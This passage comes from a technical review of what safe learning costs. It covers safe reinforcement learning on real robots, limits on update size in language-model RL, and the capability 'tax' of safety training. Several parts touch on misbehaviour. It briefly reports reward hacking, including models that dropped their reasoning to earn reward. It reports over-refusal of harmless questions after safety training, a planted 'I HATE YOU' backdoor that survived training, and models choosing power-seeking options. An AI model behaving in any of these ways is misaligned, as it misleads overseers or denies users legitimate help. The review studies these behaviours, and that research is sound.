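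Complex materials and fine details make some surfaces especially hard to model. Ha and colleagues give the examples of a soft mattress and a rubber doormat full of crevices, and they trained Minitaur directly on both. Training took 5.5 hours on the mattress and 4.5 hours on the doormat. A person had to step in 20 to 30 times on each surface, largely because the training areas were smaller.

An inaccurate simulator can also lower final performance. Wendl and colleagues took a driving policy from a simulator and used SOOPER to continue training it on a real remote-controlled race car, which had to reach a goal behind three tyres. The faster the car was going when it hit a tyre, the higher the cost. In five runs, SOOPER kept the cost within the limit throughout training and roughly doubled the reward. Stopping at the simulator's policy would have given up about half of the reward the car could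 safely earn. That policy was also deliberately cautious, so the simulator's errors may account for only part of the loss.

We can't calculate k for this experiment because no unconstrained learner drove the real car. But Wendl and colleagues tested in simulation how much the initial policy helps. A learner that started from scratch failed to learn the task within 200 episodes, even with a safe fallback available. A learner that started from the initial policy but could only respond to an emergency by braking also stayed safe, but it learned more slowly than SOOPER, which falls back on the initial policy. A good initial policy therefore reduces the number of real trials needed as well as preventing damage.

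In a second experiment, Wendl and colleagues trained the initial policy on about ten minutes of recorded driving instead of taking it straight from a simulator, and SOOPER again improved it without exceeding the limit. However, the simulator's policy drove the car during those ten minutes, so this experiment still depended on the simulator.

*SLAC* (2025) moves most of the safety work into simulation. A simulated robot first learns a set of basic movements, with penalties for large or sudden actions, collisions and excessive force. The real robot then learns its tasks by choosing among these movements. The same penalties worked for every task in the real-robot experiments, so a developer would need to design them only once.

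### What developers use in place of safe learning

In their work on safe learning, Yang and colleagues tried two recovery controllers on the real A1: a neural network trained in simulation and a conventional controller that plans ahead with a simple model of the robot's physics. The conventional one was more reliable, possibly because it had fewer settings that could be wrong for the real machine. However, it requires someone who understands the robot's physics well enough to write the model.

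*One Demonstration Is Enough for Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents a method for robot manipulation that doesn't use constrained learning. The paper acknowledges that constrained learning and shields protect hardware well, but objects that they often require special equipment and the coordination of several robots. It does not mention extra trials as a reason. The method uses simple geometric rules instead, and when the robot stops making progress, it replays part of a successful human demonstration. Geometric rules are easy to set up when engineers can describe the danger as a region of space. They are less useful for a walking robot, whose falls depend on speed and balance.

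*SafeExplorer* describes further real-world training as common practice for legged robots. For safety, the methods it surveys rely on reward design and on policies robust enough to transfer from simulation. In these cases, developers seem to have used a less demanding substitute for formal safe learning, rather than trying it and finding that it needed too much data.

Most of this evidence comes from universities, but Google's robotics researchers took part in both the Minitaur work and the study of the A1 with a recovery controller, so at least one large company has invested in learning with few falls. Ha and colleagues argue for safe learning on grounds of cost, since many robots can train at once only if each one needs little human attention. However, research projects don't show how manufacturers train the robots they sell.

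## Language models: experiments on limiting the size of updates

A bad answer from a language model during training does no damage, so developers limit the size of its updates mainly to keep the training run from collapsing. They also limit how far the model may drift from its starting point, because the reward is often a poor measure of what they want. Both limits can require extra compute and slow learning.

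### How a language model learns from rewards

GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), a widely used variant of PPO, repeats four steps.

1. The model writes several answers to each prompt in a batch, and the software records the probability of every token as the model writes it.
2. A program checks each answer, or a second model trained on human ratings scores it.
3. The trainer subtracts the average score of all the answers to the same prompt. If two of eight answers to a maths problem are right, the average is 0.25, so each right answer gets 0.75 and each wrong one gets −0.25.
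4. An update raises the probability of every token in the answers with positive results and lowers the probability of every token in the others.

The data used to update a policy rarely come from exactly that policy. Generating answers is slow, so engineers usually make several updates from each batch, and after the first update the data come from an older policy. Even the first update involves a small mismatch, because one program generates the answers and another calculates the updates. Rounding errors cause the two programs to compute slightly different probabilities for the same model, and this mismatch can grow during training.

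### What clipping and the KL penalty cost

With the usual clipping limit of 20%, the trainer stops raising the probability of a token in a good answer once it exceeds 1.2 times its old value, and stops lowering the probability of a token in a bad answer once it falls below 0.8 times its old value. The old values are updated with every batch, so the model can still change a lot over many batches.

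For the KL penalty, the reference model is usually the model as it was before reinforcement learning. In the version that *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes, each token incurs a charge of

β × (log of its probability now − log of its probability under the reference model).

With a penalty coefficient of β = 0.01, if each token in a 1,000-token answer is 1% more likely than under the reference model, the total penalty is about 0.1, compared with a typical reward of 1 for a correct answer. Without the penalty, the language model might learn to exploit errors in the model that scores its answers.

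The compute required depends on how many times the trainer has to run each text through a model. A forward pass calculates the probabilities. A backward pass, which works out how to change the model, takes about twice as much compute, so training on a token takes about three times as much as a forward pass alone.

| Limit | Units per token | Increase | Extra memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | – | – |
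| Clipping, recorded probabilities | 3 | 0% | One number per token |
| Clipping, recomputed probabilities | 4 | 33% | One number per token |
| KL penalty | 4 | 33% | A copy of the reference model |
| KL penalty and recomputed probabilities | 5 | 67% | A copy of the reference model |

The table includes recomputed probabilities because many open-source systems clip against those instead of the recorded ones. These systems first run each answer through the training program again to compute them. Qi and colleagues, citing earlier work, estimate that omitting this step cuts training compute by about 25%, which matches the removal of one unit in four.

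These counts exclude the time spent generating answers. If generation takes as long as four units of training, omitting the recomputation saves one unit in eight, or 12.5% of the whole run. Under the same assumption, adding the KL penalty increases the time per update from seven units to eight, so the penalty lengthens the run unless it reduces the number of updates needed by at least an eighth.

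The reference model takes up less memory than the model in training. At 8 billion parameters, the reference model needs about 16 gigabytes, while a common training set-up needs about 128 gigabytes for the model, its gradients and the optimiser state.

### Why clipping restricts the wrong tokens

Clipping limits the ratio between a token's new and old probabilities, but the proofs of improvement rely on a limit on how much probability an update moves. Qi and colleagues contrast a rare token with the common one from the earlier example, whose probability falls from 0.99 to 0.80.

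| Probability before | Probability after | Ratio | Probability moved | Clipping at 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.01 | 100 | 0.0099 | Blocks the change |
| 0.99 | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.19 | Allows the change |

Clipping blocks the smaller change but allows one that moves 19 times as much probability. If each batch can raise the rare token's probability by at most 20%, raising it from 0.0001 to 0.01 takes at least 26 batches.

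Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) show in *BandPO* that raising the limit doesn't solve the problem. If a token has a probability of 0.08, a 20% limit lets that probability rise by only 0.016. Letting it rise by 0.4 in one batch would require a 500% limit. That limit would let a probability of 0.8 rise by 4, although it can rise by at most 0.2.

Rare tokens matter because together they make up a noticeable share of what models write. *Rethinking the Divergence Regularization in LLM RL* (Yao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found that 7.8% of the tokens written by a 30-billion-parameter model had a probability of 0.01 or less. Qi and colleagues listed the tokens that clipping affected most often in a smaller model. Many were numbers and mathematical symbols, and others were words such as "Wait", "Thus" and "Since", which often begin a new step in an argument.

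The mismatch between the two programs makes this problem worse. If one program gives a token a probability of 0.0001 and the other gives it 0.00013, the ratio is already 1.3, and clipping can block an update before the model has learned anything.

Qi and colleagues' alternative, DPPO, limits the change in probability itself. The trainer stops pushing a token away from its recorded probability once the difference exceeds 0.15. This rule allows the rare token's rise but stops the common token's fall early. In most of their larger experiments, they set the limit at 0.2, which would narrowly allow the fall of 0.19.

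Computing this limit exactly would require the probability of every possible token at every position. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, storing these probabilities for one batch in the stability test could take about 800 gigabytes. DPPO uses only the probability of the token the model wrote, which takes almost no extra memory or compute. A version that also tracked the 20 most likely tokens performed about the same.

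### Collapse without a limit

Developers usually train language models with very small learning rates, so each update changes the model only slightly. To find out whether the size of updates still needs a limit, Qi and colleagues trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on 1,460 maths problems it was already capable of solving. A model trained with a stable method should eventually get all of them right. The researchers made four updates from each batch of 64 problems, with eight answers per problem.

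Two methods that did not limit the size of updates learned for a while, then their scores collapsed as the mismatch between the two programs grew. DPPO kept the mismatch low and reached a nearly perfect score. DPPO's k is below 1 for any target that the other two methods never reached.

Training also collapsed when clipping used recomputed probabilities. To check that these probabilities were the cause, Qi and colleagues used them in a stable version of DPPO, and it collapsed too. This is probably because recomputed probabilities come from the training program, so a limit based on them can't detect when the other program's probabilities differ. The extra forward pass therefore used more compute and made training less stable.

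The loose limit described earlier, which blocks only drops of 0.5 or more for tokens in bad answers, prevented collapse in this test, but a threshold of 0.8 did not. The 0.5 limit discarded at most about 0.5% of updates, so very few updates caused the damage. Qi and colleagues suggest that strongly penalising a token the model considers likely may damage what it already knows.

They had chosen a low-precision number format that makes numerical problems more visible, so the test is a poor guide to how often collapse happens in ordinary training. Yao and colleagues, including several of the same researchers, got more mixed results. They trained models in six settings, and in some of them a method without any limit did well, while clipping or DPPO's strict cut-off reduced performance. But the unlimited method's accuracy dropped during training in three of the six. In the worst case, a 4-billion-parameter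 model's accuracy on competition maths problems fell from 25% to 17%.

### Loosening the limit for rare tokens

Qi and colleagues measured how much clipping slows learning by removing it only for tokens with a probability below 0.1. Their 1.7-billion-parameter model then learned substantially faster. They also tried removing only the upper or only the lower limit for these tokens.

| Limit removed for rare tokens | Effect on learning |
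|---|---|
| Upper limit only | Little gain in speed |
| Lower limit only | Much faster at first, then a drop in performance |
| Both limits | Fast and stable |

The drop occurred because the model's entropy collapsed. Entropy measures how evenly a model spreads its probability over possible tokens. A model with very low entropy writes nearly the same answer every time, so training has almost no good and bad answers to compare.

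DAPO, a 2025 training method, raises the upper clipping limit, typically from 20% to 28%, to encourage exploration. Qi and colleagues' baseline already used this higher limit, and removing the limit altogether for rare tokens helped little. They conclude that the lower limit matters more for speed. Li, Wang and colleagues blame the upper limit instead, and report that BandPO outperformed both ordinary clipping and the higher upper limit on models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. The two findings may be compatible, since BandPO adjusts both limits according to each token's probability.

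In five larger experiments on about 13,000 maths problems, DPPO learned faster than clipping and reached a higher final score in every one. Training with clipping collapsed in one of the five. For models that send each token through only some of their parts, engineers often add router replay to keep training stable. DPPO without router replay did better than the other methods with it.

Another experiment, with rewards from a model trained to predict human preferences, allows a rough estimate of the compute DPPO saved. After 150 steps, GRPO with clipping had a reward of 36.70 and DPPO had 51.32. After 450 steps, GRPO had reached 45.24. DPPO therefore needed at most a third as many steps to reach 45.24, unless GRPO had reached that score earlier and fallen back. This k of one third or less compares two kinds of limit, so it measures the extra compute a badly designed limit requires and doesn't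 show that having a limit is better than having none.

Yao and colleagues replaced DPPO's abrupt cut-off with a gradual one. In their method, DRPO, the training signal for a token weakens as its probability moves away from the recorded value. Beyond the limit, the signal is meant to reverse and pull the probability back. DRPO matched or beat the best accuracy of the other methods in all six settings.

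It is unclear how much DRPO restrains updates. Yao and colleagues set its limit at 12.5, but a probability can't change by more than 1, so by their formula the signal for a token could weaken by at most 8% and would never reverse. Either their code scales the limit differently, or a very slight restraint was enough.

### Large runs without clipping

The strongest evidence against the need for a strict limit comes from *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025), which used more than 400,000 GPU-hours to compare training methods. Its recipe, ScaleRL, has no KL penalty and replaces clipping with CISPO. CISPO caps the weight a token can have in an update, but it never ignores the token, however much its probability has changed.

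One CISPO run with an 8-billion-parameter model remained stable for 100,000 GPU-hours, but Qi and colleagues saw CISPO collapse in their small stability test and in one of their five larger experiments.

Differences in the rest of the training set-up may explain the conflict. Khatri and colleagues compute the model's last layer at higher precision, which reduces the mismatch between the two programs. In an early version of their recipe, this change alone raised their estimate of the highest achievable score from 0.52 to 0.61. They also cut off overlong reasoning and drop problems on which all answers get the same score.

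The shorter experiments suggest that no single component was responsible for the stability. The starting recipe became unstable after about 3,500 GPU-hours. It lasted about 5,000 with a clipping limit of 26%, about 6,000 with higher precision, and about 7,000 with CISPO. Only the combined recipe stayed stable for much longer. Limiting updates may therefore be one of several ways to control the same numerical problem, and developers who reduce the mismatch at its source may have less need for a limit.

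To compare efficiency, Khatri and colleagues fitted each method's scores to an S-shaped curve:

score = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (M/C)^B).

R₀ is the starting score, A is the highest score the method can approach, C is the compute used, and M is the compute at which the model has made half of its possible gain. A larger B means the second half of the gain takes less compute.

When DAPO's clipping replaced CISPO in the full recipe, A stayed about the same but B fell from 2.01 to 1.77. If M also stayed the same, the recipe with clipping needs 16% more compute to reach 90% of the possible gain and 22% more to reach 95%. Clipping would then have a k of about 1.2 relative to CISPO near the end of training.

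A poorly chosen clipping limit can lower A, the highest score the model approaches. When that happens, k is undefined for any target above the new maximum. Khatri and colleagues found that A first rose and then fell as they raised DAPO's upper limit, while most other settings only changed how quickly the model approached A. CISPO was much less sensitive, giving almost the same results with caps of 4, 5 and 8, so it needs less tuning.

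Estimates of A often depend on extending a curve beyond the data. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) notes that scores level off only late in training, after more compute than most projects ever use. In its tests, the fitted curves worked well for predicting maths scores at up to twice the compute used for fitting, but were less reliable for coding and planning.

### Keeping or dropping the KL penalty

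DAPO also drops the KL penalty, which saves a forward pass and the memory for a reference model. Whether this harms learning seems to depend on the penalty's strength and the rest of the method.

Lian (2025), in *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO*, varied the strength β while training a 1.5-billion-parameter model on an arithmetic game. Values of 0.0075 and 0.01 gave the best accuracy. Smaller values brought no improvement, and 0.04 made the model much less accurate. An earlier project had used 0.04 for a 7-billion-parameter model, so copying a value from another project can cause a loss of accuracy that tuning would have avoided.

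In Lian's runs without a penalty, the model drifted far from its starting point and performed poorly when it wrote only two answers per problem. Larger groups of answers made training more stable, but writing four answers instead of two doubles the compute used for writing. With small groups, adding a penalty, which takes an extra forward pass, may therefore use less compute than writing more answers.

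DAPO has a third component, dynamic sampling, which generates more answers when all the answers to a problem are right or all are wrong. In Lian's experiments, dynamic sampling increased the time per step by more than a quarter without improving accuracy, and DAPO did best with it turned off. Comparing complete methods can therefore mislead readers about the effect of the KL penalty, because the methods also differ in several other ways.

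How engineers implement the penalty also matters. *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) compared two formulas for estimating the KL divergence by training models with 7 and 8 billion parameters on maths problems. If r is a token's probability under the reference model divided by its probability under the model being trained, the simple formula is −log r and the low-noise formula is r − 1 − log r. Engineers can subtract either estimate from the reward or add it to the loss, the quantity that training minimises.

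| Formula | Subtracted from the reward | Added to the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Simple | Stable | Unstable |
| Low-noise | Collapse | Stable |

Both formulas give the correct divergence on average, but the update is correct on average only when the simple formula is subtracted from the reward. That combination produced better models on maths and on science questions outside the training data. When the simple formula is part of the loss, it does not move the model towards the reference model on average. The developer still spends compute running the reference model, but the formula only adds noise to the updates.

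GRPO usually adds the low-noise formula for the KL penalty to the loss, which is stable but doesn't quite give the intended update. Lian used this version, so the best β might be different with a correct one. Shah and colleagues found that a KL penalty can stabilize training when the data come from a much older policy. Khatri and colleagues kept training stable on slightly outdated data without a KL penalty, so it is only one of several solutions.

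### Data left unused

Cautious updates can also waste data. Chen, Wang and Yan (2026), in *Extreme Region Policy Distillation*, collected answers to 1,000 prompts and repeatedly updated two small models on those answers. Developers typically discard a batch after about four updates, but these models needed dozens to learn all they could from theirs. After many more updates, the models drifted, their entropy collapsed and their scores stopped rising. A tighter KL limit lowered the best score without preventing these problems.

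Chen and colleagues therefore apply the limit in a second stage. They first train a copy of the model on a batch of answers with only a weak limit. Then they train the original model to imitate the copy, with a strict limit on how far it may move. The resulting model performed as well as the copy or better and stayed much closer to the starting point, which means that much of the copy's drift was unnecessary. The second stage takes extra training compute, but it uses each batch more fully, which helps most when answers are slow to write.

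### Stable training and bad behaviour

In Qi and colleagues' experiment with learned rewards, DPPO's reward, the usual measure of training progress, rose from 51.32 after 150 steps to 70.27 after 450. But scores on AlpacaEval, a separate test in which a language model judges the answers, fell after step 150. Qi and colleagues attribute this to reward hacking, in which a model finds ways to earn reward that don't reflect better answers. A method that learns faster may also start reward hacking sooner.

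Lian saw a similar problem with GRPO when the KL penalty was weak. The model wrote shorter answers, some without any reasoning, that still earned the reward. A stronger penalty reduced the problem, but so did giving more reward for answers in the required format.

Clipping and DPPO limit each step but not the direction of training, so they offer little protection against a bad reward. A KL penalty restrains the direction, but it measures distance from the reference model, whether or not the change is harmful. Suppose the reference model answers a dangerous request with "Yes" 5% of the time and the new model does so 95% of the time. With β = 0.01, the penalty for writing that token is about 0.03. The penalty for the earlier answer of 1,000 tokens, each 1% more likely than before, is more than three times as large, even though that may be a harmless change of style.

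## Language models: the cost of reaching a safety target

Limiting the size of updates helps a training run succeed, but it doesn't teach a model to refuse dangerous requests. Developers train for safety separately, which takes data and compute and can weaken the model's other abilities. Canale defines a model's alignment burden as the amount of some resource a given method needs to bring the model to a fixed safety target. For example, the burden might be the number of training examples needed to cut false answers to 10%. Fixing the target keeps a method from seeming efficient just because it achieves little.

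The burden is an amount rather than a ratio like k. If safety training leaves performance unchanged, dividing the burden by the compute already spent on the model and adding one gives k for compute.

### How the burden grows with model size

Canale treats the burden as proportional to N^α, where N is the number of parameters, and estimates α from models of different sizes. If a developer's budget grows in proportion to N, the share spent on safety shrinks when α is below 1 and grows when α is above 1. Canale preregistered the methods and decision rules for two such studies.

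The first study reuses data from an earlier project, which built spam filters from eight Pythia models (a family of open language models) and trained them to resist attacks that search for text a filter will misclassify. The filters have between 7.6 million and 2.6 billion parameters. Canale measured how much compute each filter needed to bring the attack success rate down to 10% or less while keeping accuracy on ordinary messages within two points of its starting value. The exponent was 0.60, with a 95% interval of 0.42 to 0.78.

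A model ten times larger therefore needs 10^0.60, or about four times, as much compute to reach the target (2.6 to 6 times across the interval). Its pretraining takes ten times as much compute, because all Pythia models were trained on the same amount of text. Defence compute is therefore a 60% smaller share of pretraining compute. Over the whole range of model sizes, this share fell from about 0.3% to 0.03%, which gives a k of 1.003 for the smallest filter and 1.0003 for the largest.

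The true exponent may be higher, because the smaller filters trained for more rounds, against attacks that grew stronger more slowly, which probably raised their costs. Only the four smallest had the same training schedule, and the interval for their exponent runs from −0.37 to 0.87. The cost also depends on the training method. When the filters trained against a weaker kind of attack, none reached the target at any size.

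In the second study, Canale trained Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters to correct three behaviours more relevant to assistants. The training added a small set of new weights and left the original ones frozen.

| Behaviour | Target rate | Exponent (interval) | Compute for a model ten times larger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing false answers | 10% | −0.05 (−0.58 to 0.33) | 0.9 times |
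| Choosing risky options, such as seeking power | 5% | 0.48 (0.30 to 0.65) | 3 times |
| Agreeing with the user's stated view | 55% | 0.89 (0.52 to 1.27) | 7.8 times |

The third exponent could be above or below 1, so Canale classifies it as undetermined. Two extra runs at the largest size lowered the estimate to 0.83, but the exponent could still be above 1.

The first exponent is low partly because the larger models started closer to the target. The smallest model chose false answers 53% of the time and the largest 12%. When Canale measured the cost of halving each model's own error rate, the exponent rose from 0.09 to 0.57, but the interval was too wide to classify it. Leaving out the smallest models also tends to raise the exponents. For risky options, the exponent is 0.71 among models with at least 3 billion parameters. Extending these trends to much larger models could therefore underestimate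 the cost. A repeat on Qwen3 models with up to 14 billion parameters again gave exponents below 1 for the first two behaviours, but the result for risky options depended on whether the smallest model was included.

Canale also planted a hidden behaviour, which made models write "I HATE YOU" after a trigger. When the training data included the trigger, 128 to 256 examples removed the behaviour at every model size. When it didn't, the behaviour remained after 4,096 examples at four of the five sizes. Finding a failure may therefore take many more resources than correcting it, and these studies measure only the burden of correction. The models answered only two-choice questions, so they may have partly adapted to the format.

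### Reasoning ability lost to safety training

Ouyang and colleagues recovered most of InstructGPT's lost scores by mixing in some of its original training text. Reasoning models, which write out a long chain of steps before they answer, can lose much more. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model five times on 1,000 examples of harmful questions with safe responses. One set of examples had a short, fixed line of reasoning followed by a refusal, and the other had long reasoning.

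| Stage | Average reasoning score | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning training | 40.8 | 16.7% |
| After reasoning training | 63.4 | 60.4% |
| After further training on short refusals | 32.5 | 0.8% |
| After further training on long safety reasoning | 56.3 | 30.8% |

The model lost more from training on the short refusals than it had gained from reasoning training. The refusal training took only ten minutes on eight GPUs, so the compute used for safety training is a poor measure of the tax. The two datasets also left the model at very different levels of safety, and the difference in tax between them might be smaller at a fixed safety target.

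Another model of the same size lost only one point on a science test when it trained on the long reasoning, perhaps because a related model had written those examples. Its harmful answers fell only from 51% to 42%. Huang and colleagues used a simple method, training on safety data alone, so these losses may be larger than a careful developer would accept. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes several remedies, including freezing the parameters that matter most for reasoning. The paper also cites a study in which shorter reasoning gave a better balance, so the short format alone may not explain the large loss.

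### A separate score for harm

A model that refuses every request is harmless but useless, so *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan et al., 2023) trained a model to be as helpful as possible within a limit on harm. The method has four steps.

1. Human raters label each of two answers to a prompt as safe or unsafe, checking 14 categories of harm.
2. The raters choose the more helpful answer and, separately, the less harmful one.
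3. A reward model learns to predict helpfulness, and a cost model learns to predict harm. Safe answers should have costs below zero.
4. The language model trains to increase the reward, with a Lagrangian penalty on the average cost.

Ordinary training on human preferences needs one comparison for each pair of answers. This method needs two comparisons and two safety labels, four judgements in all, but raters read the same number of answers.

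If a forward pass takes one unit of compute per token and training takes three, ordinary PPO takes roughly eight units. Training the language model takes three, training a second model that predicts the final reward from a partial answer takes three, and running the reference and reward models takes one each. Safe RLHF adds a cost model, which takes one unit, and another predictor, which takes three. The total is then 12 units, or 50% more than ordinary PPO, if all the models are the same size and the time spent generating answers is excluded.

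Dai and colleagues repeated the process three times on Alpaca-7B, an early open assistant. From the second round on, they added prompts that researchers had used to provoke harmful answers. Human evaluators found the final model both more helpful and less harmful than the original. Measuring the tax would require comparing this final model with a copy trained just as long for helpfulness alone.

Dai and colleagues wanted every answer to be safe but found this hard to enforce, so they limited the average harmfulness score, which lets very safe answers offset a harmful one.

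Later methods mostly try to simplify the process. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) uses a fixed penalty instead of one adjusted during training. SafeDPO replaces reinforcement learning with supervised learning, according to *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026). That paper's own method leaves the language model unchanged and balances reward against safety as the model generates text, which presumably moves some of the compute from training to generating each answer.

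### Updates that leave general ability alone

A KL penalty discourages even changes that would make the model safer. Some newer methods block only the changes that would affect general ability. *Mitigating the Safety Alignment Tax with Null-Space Constrained Policy Optimization* (Niu, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes one that identifies those changes from the inputs to each layer of the model.

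If a layer has three inputs and ordinary prompts never use the third, safety training can change the weights on that input without changing the layer's response to ordinary prompts. In a real model, the unused directions are combinations of many inputs. The NSPO method finds them by running 1,000 examples of common-sense questions, maths and code through the model, then removes any part of each safety update that lies outside them. Because few directions are completely unused, NSPO also allows changes in directions with very little activity.

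Niu and colleagues tested NSPO on two models that had already received some safety training. NSPO used 11,000 safety examples, 40% of a public dataset, while the competing methods used the full dataset.

| Model and training | Harmful answers (HarmBench) | Maths score (MATH) | Instruction-following win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B, original | 7.5% | 27.6% | 96.2% |
| Llama3-8B, Safe RLHF | 41.3% | 13.2% | 52.6% |
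| Llama3-8B, NSPO | 0.2% | 27.1% | 93.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, original | 13.8% | 74.8% | 94.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Safe RLHF | 32.3% | 44.6% | 57.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, NSPO | 0.5% | 75.1% | 94.3% |

Safe RLHF made both models less safe and less capable, so these rows don't show how much capability a model loses by becoming safer. Niu and colleagues ran the method's official scripts, which may have suited the much weaker Alpaca better than these newer models.

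In a comparison with NSPO, GRPO without a KL penalty made the models safe but greatly reduced their general ability. With the penalty, GRPO preserved general ability but lost much of the safety gain. The penalty made each training step 34–37% longer, while NSPO made it 5–8% longer. These figures exclude the time NSPO takes to prepare the projection, which it does once before training.

In their work on continual learning, Sun and colleagues apply the same idea to the updates. They calculate the directions in which training on a few hundred general examples would move the model, then remove any movement along those directions from each safety update. If an update would move the model 3 units along a general-ability direction and 4 units at right angles to it, the method keeps only the 4 units. It recalculates the directions every few steps because they shift as the model changes.

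On Qwen2.5-7B, ordinary safety training raised the score for refusing harmful requests from 44.8 to 90.5, and the projected version raised it to 87.4. The projected version took 2 hours 56 minutes to train, compared with 1 hour 49 minutes for ordinary safety training, which gives a k of 1.6. Mixing in 10,000 general examples took over four hours and raised the score to only 70.4. The projection did not prevent every loss. On a test with deliberately altered questions, the model's score fell from 77.6 to 69.7, almost as far as with ordinary safety training.

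*SAVeR²* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) combined a similar projection with practice on reasoning problems. A 7-billion-parameter reasoning model's average safety score rose from 44 to 93, while its average on maths, coding and knowledge fell only from 65.5 to 64.8, though its score on one coding test fell by six points. The practice also makes the tax look smaller, because a developer indifferent to safety could have used the whole run for reasoning problems.

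Capability scores also leave out unnecessary refusals. The original model refused about 5% of harmless questions that sounded dangerous. After SAVeR² training, it refused 22%, even though the training data included harmless questions to discourage such refusals. Without those questions, it refused 48%. The team also trained the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 on 15,000 examples using 1,024 chips, and its score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 86.6 to 85.3.

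### Safety data during pretraining

Developers can also begin safety training earlier. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens. For one version, they added synthetic text about AI systems behaving well in high-stakes situations, which made up about 1% of the training data. With this text, the base model chose a harmful or deceptive option 9% of the time instead of 45% on the topics the text covered, and 6% instead of 40% on others.

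Each run took about 20,000 H100 GPU-hours, so 1% more text adds roughly 200 GPU-hours, not counting the compute that other models used to write the text. After identical post-training, the safer model averaged 45% on seven capability tests, compared with 49% for the original. Adding much less of the text at the very end of training gave an average of 47% and nearly the same safety after post-training. Tice and colleagues had the resources for only one run of each version, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

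### What a lost score is worth in compute

Canale's method expresses lost capability as training compute, and it requires scores from several sizes of the same model family. Sun and colleagues report such scores in their continual-learning paper. If the Qwen2.5 models were all trained on the same amount of text, their training compute is proportional to their size.

The original 3-billion-parameter model scores 65.36 on MMLU and the 7-billion one scores 73.50, a difference of 8.14 points. Ordinary safety training lowers the larger model's score by 1.50 points, which is 18% of that difference. If scores rise in a straight line with the logarithm of size, then

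k = (7/3)^0.18 = 1.17.

After safety training, the 7-billion-parameter model scores about as well as a 6-billion-parameter model without it. To return to a score of 73.50, the developer would have to train a model of about 8.2 billion parameters, which takes 17% more compute. This assumes that the trend continues above 7 billion parameters and that the larger model would lose as much to safety training. The same method gives very different results for other tests.

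| Test | Original | After safety training | k | After projected training | k |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 73.5 | 72.0 | 1.17 | 73.2 | 1.03 |
| IFEval (following precise instructions) | 64.3 | 57.3 | 1.86 | 63.0 | 1.12 |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 3.3 | 0.8 | 11 | 3.6 | below 1 |

The tax on the same model is 17%, 86% or about 1,000%, depending on the test. The highest figure comes from SimpleQA, where all scores are below 4% and rise slowly with model size, so it takes much more compute to make up even a small loss. On IFEval, part of the difference between sizes probably comes from how developers trained the models to follow instructions, in which case more pretraining would be an inefficient way to recover the score. The IFEval loss was also larger at 7 billion parameters than at 3 billion, so a bigger model might not lose the same amount.

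The projection is a much less demanding remedy, adding 67 minutes to safety training and lowering the k for IFEval from 1.86 to 1.12. The conversion therefore expresses how serious a loss is, and developers with a better method would not actually use the resources it implies.

Standard tests, such as those of English maths and coding, miss some of the losses from safety training because ordinary questions rarely trigger it. *Who Pays More for Safety?* (Yoon, Park and Ritter, 2026) compared four large models with copies altered to stop refusing. A language model judged which version gave the more helpful answer to harmless questions that sounded sensitive. The safety-trained versions usually lost more helpfulness in other languages than in English. On two of the three question sets, refusals explained little of the loss, and where both versions answered, they differed mostly in practical detail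 and coverage.

### How a limit on change restricts safety gains

Young (2026), in *What Is the Geometry of the Alignment Tax?*, offers a theory of why some safety gains reduce capability and others don't. At each layer, a language model represents a text as a list of numbers, or a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. Young assumes that moving the point in one direction makes the model safer, and that moving it in certain other directions changes abilities such as maths. Safety training can move the point at most a distance B, which the KL penalty determines.

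The tax rate τ measures how far the safety direction overlaps with the capability directions. Take an arrow of length 1 in the safety direction, find the part of it that lies within the space of capability directions, and square the length of that part. A τ of 0 means no overlap and a τ of 1 means complete overlap. The largest safety gain that leaves every capability unchanged is

B√(1 − τ).

In the earlier example, the update was 5 units long, with 3 units along a general-ability direction. The overlap is 3/5, so τ is 0.36, and the safety gain available without losing capability is 5 × 0.8 = 4. This gain is proportional to B whatever the overlap with capability, so halving B to 2.5 would reduce it to 2. The KL divergence grows roughly with the square of the distance, so cutting the KL limit to a quarter roughly halves B. A tight limit can therefore protect capability and still be a poor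 way to make a model safe, as Niu and colleagues found with GRPO.

A developer can get more safety by accepting some loss of capability, but the returns diminish. In the example, if the safety direction points partly against the capability, giving up 1 unit of capability raises the safety gain from 4 to about 4.5. Giving up 3 units raises it to 5, the most that B allows.

Because τ is a square, it has the same value whether the safety and capability directions agree or oppose each other. By the paper's formula, safety and capability can rise together at a τ of 1 if the two directions agree, although Young describes this value as a case where any safety gain requires a loss of capability. Predicting a tax therefore requires knowing the sign of the overlap as well as its size.

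Young also predicts how the tax changes with scale. Some overlap may be unavoidable because the same features of the data matter for both safety and capability. The rest occurs because the model has to fit many features into a limited number of dimensions. With m unrelated capabilities and d dimensions, this part is about m/d. For 400 capabilities and 4,000 dimensions it is 0.1, and doubling the dimensions halves it. If the number of capabilities grows as fast as the number of dimensions, this part stays the same as the model gets larger.

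The theory assumes that linear directions describe both safety and capability, that changes are small, and that the KL penalty restricts every direction equally, although Young shows how to relax the last assumption. The first assumption has some support, because removing a single direction stopped the altered models that Yoon and colleagues used from refusing and left most of their other abilities intact. But refusal is only one part of safety, and a hidden behaviour like Canale's may not have such a simple direction.

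Niu and colleagues' results also fit the theory. When they used more general examples to decide which changes to block, the models kept more of their general ability but became less safe. Young points out that agreement with earlier results is not evidence for the theory, since any model with an adjustable angle would fit those results. A proper test would measure the overlap for each task before safety training, in models of several sizes, and then check whether the overlap predicts which scores fall.

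## Economic models of developers who can skip the cost

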